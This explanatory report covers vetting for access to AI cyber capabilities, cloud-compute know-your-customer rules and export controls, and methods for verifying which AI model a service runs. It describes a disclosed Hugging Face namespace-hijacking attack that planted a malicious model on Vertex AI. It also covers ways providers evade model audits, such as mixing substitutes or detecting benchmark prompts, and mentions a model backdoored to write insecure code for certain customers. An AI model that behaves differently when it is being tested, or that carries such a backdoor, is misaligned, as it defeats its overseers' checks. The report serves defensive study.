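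Requiring an original document and a live selfie makes it harder to use a scan bought online. Neither company appears to have published how many forged documents get through. OpenAI acknowledged a fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, and asked their owners to reapply. It did not say how many accounts were affected or whether any belonged to impostors.

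A front company could pass some checks without falsifying anything. An intelligence service could register a small testing firm, hire two certified testers, take on a real client and apply to Anthropic a year later. These checks would keep out a criminal who wants access quickly, but not a government willing to spend a year preparing.

### Insiders

A genuine security professional can also misuse legitimate access. Someone approved to test one hospital's security could ask a model for the same help against another hospital that has not agreed to a test.

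Anthropic requires organizations in its two higher tiers to confirm that they run background checks, but these checks cannot reveal what an employee will do later. The lowest tier, Defense Access, can include people whom nobody has vetted for this work, because when a company on Anthropic's Team plan gets access, all of its users receive it automatically.

Both companies therefore continue to monitor behavior after approval. Anthropic's cyber program requires members to let Anthropic keep their data, although some customers are exempt. Anthropic is also preparing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in which the data stays in the customer's cloud storage and automated monitors check it there. Anthropic says the customer will carry out any human review by default. This protects confidential work, but a dishonest member of the customer's security team might be able to influence the review of their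 own activity.

### Honest researchers who cannot get in

The rules exclude some honest people. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak to people under 18 or in some regions, and it says that people with employer-managed accounts cannot turn on the security setting that individual applicants need. Neither company normally accepts individual applications for its higher cyber tiers, so an independent researcher who writes exploits for a living has to join or found an organization to apply.

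Others meet the published requirements and are still refused. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company describes passing Persona's identity check and then being turned down by OpenAI four or five times. Anthropic had approved the researcher immediately. A colleague got into OpenAI's program after trying on several devices, which suggests a technical fault. One user's report is not enough to tell how common such failures are.

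OpenAI and Anthropic treat failed applicants differently. OpenAI says its support staff cannot overturn a verification decision or explain the checks behind it, although the system sometimes offers another attempt. Anthropic lets people who fail its identity check contact its staff, and lets applicants rejected from its cyber program reapply after seven days, with better evidence if they have it.

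Neither company appears to have published how many people apply to its cyber program, how many it refuses, or how many approved members it later catches misusing a model, so outsiders cannot estimate either kind of error. Anthropic says only that decisions on Red Team Access are taking longer than its two-week target because of high demand.

More precise classifiers can help people who cannot pass the vetting. Beginning with Fable 5.1, Anthropic has allowed ordinary users, including independent researchers, to look for software vulnerabilities without applying for access, for example by searching a program's source code. It expected the new cyber safeguards to interrupt Claude Code users about 60% less often. A request to write an exploit still goes to a weaker model, which for Fable 5.2 is usually Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

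## Know-your-customer rules for cloud computing

Vetting the users of existing AI models does not stop a group from training a model of its own. Training an advanced model takes thousands of specialized chips, and most developers rent them from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft instead of building a data center. Some researchers and officials therefore want cloud providers to check their customers, much as banks do.

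### The gap in the chip controls

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. But a Chinese company that could not buy the chips could rent them in another country and use them over the internet. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, treated rented computing power like cloud software and did not count remote access to it as an export, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

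Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued against a complete ban on American cloud providers renting advanced computing power to Chinese customers. A cloud provider knows how much each customer uses and can cut anyone off, whereas a seller cannot take back an exported chip or control what the buyer does with it. A ban would also push Chinese customers toward other suppliers, where the United States could not monitor them. Egan and Heim preferred to restrict only the largest and riskiest uses, which requires providers to know who their customers are. At the time, no law required American providers to verify customers' identities before renting out advanced computing power.

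### Egan and Heim's proposal

The checks would apply to any provider with enough chips to train a leading model. In 2023 that meant a few large companies, including Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Nvidia and Oracle. Egan and Heim also raised the possibility of covering companies that train models on their own chips.

A provider would have to check only customers whose total use crossed a threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount of computation used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the best models. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train. Providers already bill by the hour for each chip, so they can calculate a customer's total without looking at the customer's data:

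total operations = chips × hours × 3,600 × operations per chip per second

If the threshold is 2 × 10^25 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a customer renting 10,000 chips would cross it after about 58 days. Egan and Heim proposed warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, which in this example would come after about 29 and 46 days. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the check would lose access.

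Few customers would probably cross the threshold unexpectedly, because most use either far less computing power than the threshold or far more. Customers who order thousands of chips also usually book in advance and negotiate with sales staff, so a provider could complete the know-your-customer check before the work began.

| Subject | What the provider would collect or watch |
|---|---|
| The company | Proof of incorporation, registered address, directors, tax number |
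| Its owners and key staff | Names, birth dates, nationalities, home addresses, government ID numbers |
| Its purpose | A general description of the work, and details of anyone to whom it rents the chips onward |
| Its use over time | Unexpected increases, and patterns that do not fit the stated purpose |

The provider would check the information in the first two rows against government registries. It would also report any customer that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Possible warning signs include being on a sanctions list, having unclear funding, or requesting much more computing power than the leading models need.

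Some of the signs would also apply to honest customers. One is a director who is currently affiliated with a research institution in a country of concern, which could describe a professor with a visiting post in Shanghai. The provider would report the customer to the government and would not automatically refuse service, but a nervous provider might refuse anyway.

The threshold would also become outdated quickly. Egan and Heim expected the computation used in training to keep doubling every 6 to 12 months. At that rate, the leading models would use 8 to 64 times as much after three years, and a threshold fixed in 2023 would by now catch many developers far behind the leaders. More efficient training methods have the opposite effect, because they let developers build equally capable models with less computation, which could fall below the threshold. Egan and Heim therefore wanted regular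 reviews. They accepted that the scheme would miss dangerous models that need little computing power, such as some specialized models in biology and chemistry.

### The proposed rule of 2024

On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed its own customer checks. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) explains that American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would generally have had to verify the identity of every foreign customer. The proposal was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme, which would have exempted small customers. Providers would also have needed a way to tell which customers were foreign.

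The proposal would have separately required providers to report large training runs. According to Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, a provider would have had to file a report when it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with abilities useful for malicious cyber activity. "Knowledge" included awareness of a high probability, so a provider could not escape the duty by deliberately avoiding the facts.

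The rule appears never to have taken effect. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. The proposal rested on two executive orders, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, in January 2025.

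The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill would let BIS require licenses for remote access to controlled technology and penalize violations. It went to the Senate Banking Committee, but the Senate does not appear to have passed it by December 2026. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

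A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted without waiting for the Senate. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19. Under the rule, a chip exporter needs a license if it knows that a data center will use the chips to provide a large amount of computing power to certain foreign-based or foreign-owned companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China.

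The rule sets the limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000, a measure of the chips' combined speed, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia's H100 chip has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. Unlike Egan and Heim's threshold, the limit does not depend on how long a customer uses the chips. At the speed assumed in the earlier example, 760 chips would take about two years to perform 2 × 10^25 operations. A company could therefore stay under the limit and still train a smaller model, but it would fall far behind competitors with 10,000 chips.

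The rule is mainly an identity-based control because it depends on who ultimately owns the customer. Chip exporters and data centers must investigate their customers, including any indirect owners. A data center that already serves covered companies above the limit must obtain a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or face restrictions on future exports.

The rule targets data centers abroad. Unlike the 2024 proposal, it does not require American cloud providers to identify all their foreign customers. BIS also now requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parent companies are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files certain reports.

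The remote-access restriction has an exception for commercial recommender systems, which online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exception depends on what the customer does with the chips, and a retailer may also develop language models, as Alibaba does with Qwen. A data center that relies on the exception therefore needs some way to tell whether a customer is using the chips for recommendations or to train a language model.

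### What a provider can tell without reading customer data

A cloud provider usually promises not to look at its customers' programs and data. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to do so. They can still observe the following:

- **Number and type of chips.** Training a large model needs thousands of advanced chips at once, while a company answering a few customers' questions may need only a handful.
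- **Duration.** A training run may occupy the same chips continuously for weeks.
- **Network layout and traffic.** In training, the chips constantly exchange results with one another, so developers order clusters with fast connections between chips. A service that answers users sends more of its traffic to and from the outside.
- **Power draw.** Chips that train a model together tend to work and pause in step, so their power use rises and falls together. The power used to answer users' questions tends to follow demand and may drop at night.

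None of this proves what a customer is doing. A weather simulation can also occupy many connected machines for weeks, and a popular chatbot can use as many chips as a training run. Some training methods have a model write millions of answers and learn from the best ones, which looks partly like answering users.

Egan and Heim thought that chip-hours and cluster layout would usually be enough to decide when to ask a customer more questions. They left network traffic to future research. They gave no error rates for any of these signals, so their paper does not show how often a provider would mistake one kind of work for another. They also acknowledged that customers' statements about their plans would be hard to verify.

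Even a perfect count of chip-hours would overstate the computation used to train the final model, because developers run many experiments first. Egan and Heim estimated that the total may be two to four times the computation used in the final run. A developer could therefore cross the threshold while training a model whose final run used only a quarter to half of the threshold amount.

### Shell companies, resellers and split jobs

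A customer can get around an identity check by buying through another company. A shell company has little or no business of its own and may exist only to hide its owners. A reseller may run a real business, but the provider sees the reseller's name rather than those of the people using the chips, as happened with resellers of Claude accounts. Both the 2024 proposal and the 2026 rule tried to cover the parties behind the direct customer, but each depends on someone discovering who they are.

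The standard remedy is to require companies to name their beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control them. Egan and Heim hoped that a US reporting rule due to start in January 2024 would help. It covered anyone who owned at least 25% of a company or exercised substantial control over it. Five partners with 20% each would not meet the ownership test, so a provider would have to work out which of them was in control. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from the rule, which made it much less useful for identifying the owners of cloud customers.

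Splitting a job weakens controls based on use. If the customer in the earlier example rented 2,000 chips from each of five providers, each provider would see only 20% of the threshold, and none would receive the first warning. Splitting the job also works at a single provider if the customer opens accounts through five shell companies.

However, splitting work across data centers seriously hampers the training of a single large model, because chips in different data centers exchange results much more slowly than chips in one cluster. This delay matters less for work that divides into independent pieces, such as generating training examples. The 2026 rule also counts "linked" data centers together, so a customer who connected several sites to train one model might bring them all over the limit.

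Providers could catch more split jobs by comparing customer lists, although American antitrust law may restrict what competitors share. Egan and Heim suggested a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. The method would miss a customer who used a different shell company with each provider, unless the providers compared owners or payment details as well as names.

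The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company at the center of a chip-smuggling investigation, shows how hard it can be to trace ownership and use. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries a Reuters report on internal documents that recorded US$13.3 billion in contracts for export-controlled Nvidia hardware. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) adds that Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore unit of Alibaba, appeared often in the records and had agreements for computing capacity through 2028. The US$13.3 billion total combines contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it does not measure how many chips Megaspeed received.

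A check on the direct customer would have found a Singapore company in both cases, Megaspeed for the chips and Apex for the computing power. Megaspeed also had seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026). About US$300 million of the recorded deals were cloud agreements between Megaspeed's own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. An outsider who saw only those contracts could not tell who would ultimately use the chips.

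The records do not show that Alibaba broke the law. Before November 2026, BIS's published position was that renting out computing power was not an export, although Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains "contestable assertions" about whether earlier arrangements were legal.

Some of the hardware may never have reached its intended data center. Early in 2026, Indonesian police acting on an FBI request raided a Megaspeed subsidiary and found empty server racks and no chips (Soeriaatmadja, 2026, *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary*). Cloud monitoring can't help here because diverted chips don't appear in any honest provider's billing records, so an inspector has to count the chips in person.

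The authorities were slow to make sense of the company's affairs. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. A cloud provider vetting such a customer would have less time and could not compel anyone to produce documents.

### What banks' experience suggests

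Banks have combined identity checks with monitoring for decades. American banks must identify their customers and the owners of business customers, and look more closely at those who seem risky. They must also monitor transactions and report suspicious ones to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury. Egan and Heim modeled their scheme on this system.

The early history of bank reporting rules suggests that such rules change little unless regulators enforce them. From 1972 to 1985, regulators did not enforce the requirements, and few banks complied. Reports increased sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split larger sums across several days or banks. This practice, called structuring, is now a crime in itself. A public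 threshold for computing power would encourage customers to split computing jobs in the same way. A law against deliberately doing so would at least allow authorities to punish the cases that investigators found.

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and so benefits when the task looks large. FinCEN, the US agency that receives the institutions' reports, had a budget of $229 million in 2024. If both US figures are right, the institutions spent nearly 180 times that amount.

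Spending does not measure how much crime the system catches. If launderers are as rare among a bank's customers as attackers are among an AI service's users, most alerts will be false even when the monitoring is fairly accurate. The bank risks a penalty if it fails to report a launderer but usually loses little by filing an unnecessary report, so it has a reason to report doubtful alerts to the government.

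Fronts are easier to find among customers for large-scale computing, because so few customers need it. If 200 customers crossed the threshold and 4 were fronts, investigators could examine all 200 by hand. Egan and Heim proposed government spot checks for the same reason. This advantage would disappear under a rule like the 2024 proposal, which covered every foreign customer regardless of size.

Banks also turn away honest people. A bank that suspects a customer but expects little profit from them may close the account instead of paying to investigate, a practice known as de-risking. The bank then never learns whether its suspicion was correct. The 2026 rule gives data centers a similar incentive to turn away a Malaysian startup with Chinese investors, even if its ultimate parent is not Chinese, because proving this could cost more than the contract is worth. Small customers are less likely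 to be turned away under a rule with a high threshold, because a provider has no reason to investigate someone who rents eight chips.

Banks still find it difficult to identify the real owners of their business customers, even after decades of practice. FinCEN is still revising the rules, and in November 2026 it proposed changes to how often banks must collect ownership information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). Cloud providers could reuse much of the information that companies already give their banks, but they would also copy its errors.

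Cloud providers would also have less international support than banks. Banks check customers under common international standards, and 166 national financial intelligence units share information through the Egmont Group. Egan and Heim proposed a similar international organization for computing power. Without one, a developer refused by an American provider can look for another in a country with looser rules.

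A bank also sees the amount, sender and recipient of a transaction, whereas a cloud provider sees only how heavily its chips are used. A bank can sometimes freeze stolen money after discovering a crime. A cloud provider that identifies a customer after training has finished can close the account, but the customer may already have downloaded the model.

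## Lists of approved models and tests of which model is answering

Customers have trouble finding out which AI model is answering them, much as cloud providers have trouble finding out who their customers are. An organization that permits or bans a model by name relies on a declared identity, because the supplier chooses the name.

### Permitting and banning models by name

In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security published an order banning products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies must stop buying these products, keep them off lists of approved products and remove them from their systems. Agencies can request exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems. Private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek, according to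 The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

The June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied only to those two models, but the DHS order on DeepSeek also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so a software company can run one on its own computers and sell it under another name. An agency that buys a document-search tool may not know which model it uses. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, describes tracking these products as a major challenge.

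The ban also covers some uses to which one of its main reasons does not apply. *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) reports that the government cited servers in China and the risk that China could obtain sensitive data. DeepSeek called the ban an overstretching of national security. An agency that ran the downloaded weights on its own isolated computers would still need an exception, even though it would send no data to China. It might still worry about hidden flaws in the model.

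Allowlists of models are common too. Google's Vertex AI, a service for building and running AI models, puts a green check mark next to models that Google has verified for deployment. Many of these models come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

### Repository names that change hands

A model on Hugging Face has a two-part name made up of its owner's name and its own, such as AIOrg/Translator_v1. Software often downloads a model by this name alone. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* how an attacker could exploit this.

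1. A developer deletes its Hugging Face account, which makes the account name available again.
2. An attacker registers the name and uploads a malicious model under the old model's name.
3. Software that still uses the old name downloads the attacker's model.

Users may notice a problem between the first two steps, because downloads fail. They get no such warning if the developer transferred the model to another account before deleting the old one. Hugging Face then redirects requests to the model's new location until an attacker registers the old name, so downloads keep working.

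Saraf and Balassiano found models on Vertex AI that Google still listed as verified although their owners' accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their own server. When they deployed the model through Vertex AI, they gained access to the container (an isolated software environment) in which it ran. The same attack worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

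Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans daily for models whose owners have disappeared and blocks their deployment on Vertex AI. Saraf and Balassiano describe no equivalent fix at Microsoft or Hugging Face, and wrote in September 2025 that the risk still existed. A daily scan could miss a name that an attacker registered within hours of the owner's departure.

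### File hashes and signatures

Saraf and Balassiano advise developers to specify the exact version of a model, or to keep their own copy. On Hugging Face, a version's identifier is a hash, a short string calculated from the contents. Changing even one number in the model's weights changes the hash, and an attacker cannot feasibly build a malicious model with the same hash as the original. A program that requests the old version from a hijacked repository would therefore get an error instead of the attacker's file.

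Hashes work well for an allowlist but badly for a blocklist. If an agency banned DeepSeek's files by their hashes, a supplier could change one weight out of billions and the file would no longer match, although the model would behave almost identically. An allowlist of hashes would reject the altered file, but it would also reject a harmless copy converted to another file format.

A hash must come from a trustworthy source. If users copy it from the same page as the file, an attacker who controls the page can replace both. A developer can address this by signing the hash with a private key, which shows that the developer approved the file. Operators of AI agents sign web requests in the same way. An attacker who registered the developer's abandoned name would not have the private key. Signing also lets the developer release a new version without every user adding another hash to a list. However,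 users need a reliable way to learn which key belongs to which developer, and anyone who stole the key could sign anything.

A correct hash and a valid signature do not show that a model is safe. A model that its developer trained to write insecure code for certain customers would have both. A model that passed every safety test can still become dangerous when a company gives it new instructions or access to a bank account, neither of which changes the hash of its weights.

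### Comparing two sets of answers

Someone who uses a model through an API never receives the file, so they cannot hash it. The provider could save money by running a smaller or compressed model instead. Quantization compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits. The compressed model gives similar but not identical answers.

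Asking a model its name does not help much in identifying it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that models usually named their family and developer but not their size or whether they were compressed. A provider can also instruct a model to claim another identity.

Comparing individual answers doesn't show which model is answering, because models normally generate text partly at random. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) therefore proposed comparing many answers statistically. An auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets of answers could have come from the same source.

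The test uses a distance called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It compares how similar the answers are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. Write k for the similarity of two answers, x and x′ for two answers from the trusted model, y and y′ for two answers from the service, and E for an average. Then

MMD = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 × E[k(x, y)]

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit". The trusted model answers "apple" 80% of the time and "pear" 20%, while the service gives each answer 50% of the time. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. *AgentProv* (2026) uses a similar measure to compare which tools AI agents choose.

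| Pair of answers | Chance that they match |
|---|---|
| Both from the trusted model | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
| Both from the service | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 |
| One from each | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 |

The distance is 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18. If the service used the same model with the same settings, all three chances would be 0.68 and the distance would be zero.

Two long answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues mainly used a different similarity measure, which counts the positions where two answers have the same word fragment or character. Two paragraphs can therefore score as similar without being identical.

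Chance alone makes two samples differ a little, so the auditor needs a threshold. The auditor can set one by mixing the two sets of answers, splitting them at random into two new sets and recalculating the distance, perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a distance at least as large as the original one, the auditor concludes that the service differs from the trusted model. A service running the trusted model with identical settings would then fail about 5% of the time.

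### What the original audit found

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on models they had altered themselves. They used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each model. The median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of compression and a watermark. The test usually did better when they swapped in a different model, detecting every swap except some between closely related models in Meta's Llama family.

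They then audited 31 services, run by nine companies, that each offered one of four Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta had published the weights, so the researchers could run trusted copies. They compared each service with its model at full precision and at 16-bit precision, and flagged the service only if it differed from both.

The test flagged 11 of the 31 services: four from Perplexity, three from Amazon, two from Groq and one each from Fireworks and Replicate. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each test cost less than $1, even on the most expensive service.

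Together AI passed every test even though it disclosed that it compressed models, so passing did not prove that a service ran the original weights. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that nobody shared the results with the companies before publication.

An honest service could also be flagged. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the trusted model's, which could result from a different temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers also choose their own hidden instructions, repetition penalties and software, usually without documenting them. A test with only one reference setup can mistake any of these choices for a substituted model.

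Later tests are designed to separate the two explanations. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a method that flagged 78% of substituted models but only 8% of services that had changed the temperature slightly. It also flagged 61% of services that ran the right model with a different level of reasoning effort. Whether these are false positives depends on what the provider promised. A customer who paid for extensive reasoning would want to know that the provider had reduced it.

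### How a dishonest provider could pass

Cai and colleagues examined how a provider could avoid detection, for example by using the substitute for only some requests, chosen at random. When they replaced 20% of a large model's answers with answers from a compressed version, the test detected the difference about 5% of the time, no more often than it would wrongly flag an honest provider.

The formula explains why mixing works so well. If a share r of the answers comes from the substitute, then

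MMD with mixing = r² × MMD without mixing.

In the fruit example, a provider that used the substitute for 20% of requests would reduce the distance from 0.18 to 0.0072, or 4% of its original size, while keeping 20% of the savings. An auditor would need roughly 25 times as many answers to detect the substitute as reliably, so mixing is more likely to evade a small audit than a large one. If an ordinary test costs $1, the larger test would still cost only about $25.

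The provider could also try to recognize audits. It could send prompts it identified as coming from a well-known benchmark to the real model and everything else to the substitute. An auditor can avoid this by using prompts from everyday work, but the test also needs several answers to each prompt, and the repetition could reveal the audit. Spreading the requests over several accounts would help, as it does for distillers.

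Some compressed models are hard to detect even when no one tries to disguise them. Cai and colleagues found that the test detected 8-bit versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher median detection rate, 77.4%, perhaps partly because they also tested cruder compression and watermarks.

Auditors can identify a model more reliably if the provider reveals the probability that the model assigned to each word, but many providers do not. The auditor also needs a trusted source of answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test that compares each answer with about 100 from a reference model that the auditor runs, and uses that model's internal probabilities. An outsider cannot run this test on Claude or GPT-5, because their weights are secret. The auditor would have to use the developer's own service as the reference, and the developer can change its model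 without telling anyone.

### Resellers that claim to offer leading models

Unofficial resellers, like the ones that ran thousands of fraudulent Claude accounts, may also substitute another model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. A paper that relied on a reseller may therefore report results for a model that its authors never used.

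Zhang and colleagues tested eight models at each of three popular resellers, or 24 combinations. To fingerprint each model, they sent it selected questions and compared the answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers best matched a model other than the one advertised. In three more, the advertised model was the best match, but the answers were unusually different from its known answers.

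False alarms probably do not explain most of these failures. When the researchers set up their own honest and dishonest services, the method missed 5% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases. At that rate, 24 honest services would produce fewer than one false alarm on average. The method from Gao and colleagues missed 18.67% of substitutions and wrongly flagged 4.67% of honest cases.

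The identity of the substitute is less certain. At two resellers, the model sold as "GPT-5" most resembled GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model. But it scored only about 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult math test, a smaller drop than one would expect from such a weak model. The resellers may have used GLM-4-9B for only some requests, or the fingerprint may have been matched to the wrong model. In four other cases, the best match was a newer or larger relative of the advertised model, which does not look like an attempt to cut costs.

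A matching fingerprint did not guarantee good service either. All three resellers' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model but answered only about 37% of questions on a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off. Checking identity or price would not have revealed the low accuracy, but a simple test of medical questions did.

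Some resellers now advertise that they have passed model verification. Passing is weak evidence of which model will answer the next day, because a reseller can change models at any time.

### Hardware attestation

A provider can offer stronger evidence by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the provider's other software cannot alter. The check works as follows:

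1. The hardware calculates hashes of the software and weights loaded into the protected area.
2. It signs them with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the expected ones.

This shows which model the protected area is running, without giving the user the weights. The user's connection must end inside that area. Otherwise, the provider could present evidence from one machine and answer from another.

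The slowdown from protection can be small. Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without protection. Protection reduced total output by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15% with a single request, but commercial services usually handle many requests at once.

However, providers have to cooperate, and they need suitable hardware and software that outsiders can inspect. The model's developer must also publish a hash for comparison, and the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer. A compressed version of the model would have a different hash, so this method would catch the substitution that is hardest to detect with statistical tests, unless the user had approved that version too.

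### Checking thousands of models

Suppose a large company uses 5,000 models. In the first two rows below, it has a 140-gigabyte copy of each model. In the last row, it uses them all through other companies' services. It can read files at one gigabyte a second, and each statistical test costs $1.

| What the company checks | Cost of checking 5,000 models | When to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Almost nothing | When the list changes |
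| Hash | About 8 days on one machine | When a file changes |
| Distribution of answers | $5,000, plus reference answers | Regularly, because a provider can switch models at any time |

The company could divide the hashing among eight machines and finish in a day. Testing every service once a week would cost about $260,000 a year, and the company would also have to collect trusted answers for each model.

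The company would then have to investigate the alarms. If 100 of the 5,000 services used a substitute, a test with a 77.4% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate would flag about 77 of them and 245 honest services, so only 24% of the flagged services would be dishonest. Testing the flagged services again would leave about 60 dishonest and 12 honest ones, raising that share to 83%, if the errors were random. An honest provider that uses an unusual temperature would fail every time, so the company would have to ask the provider for its settings to clear it.
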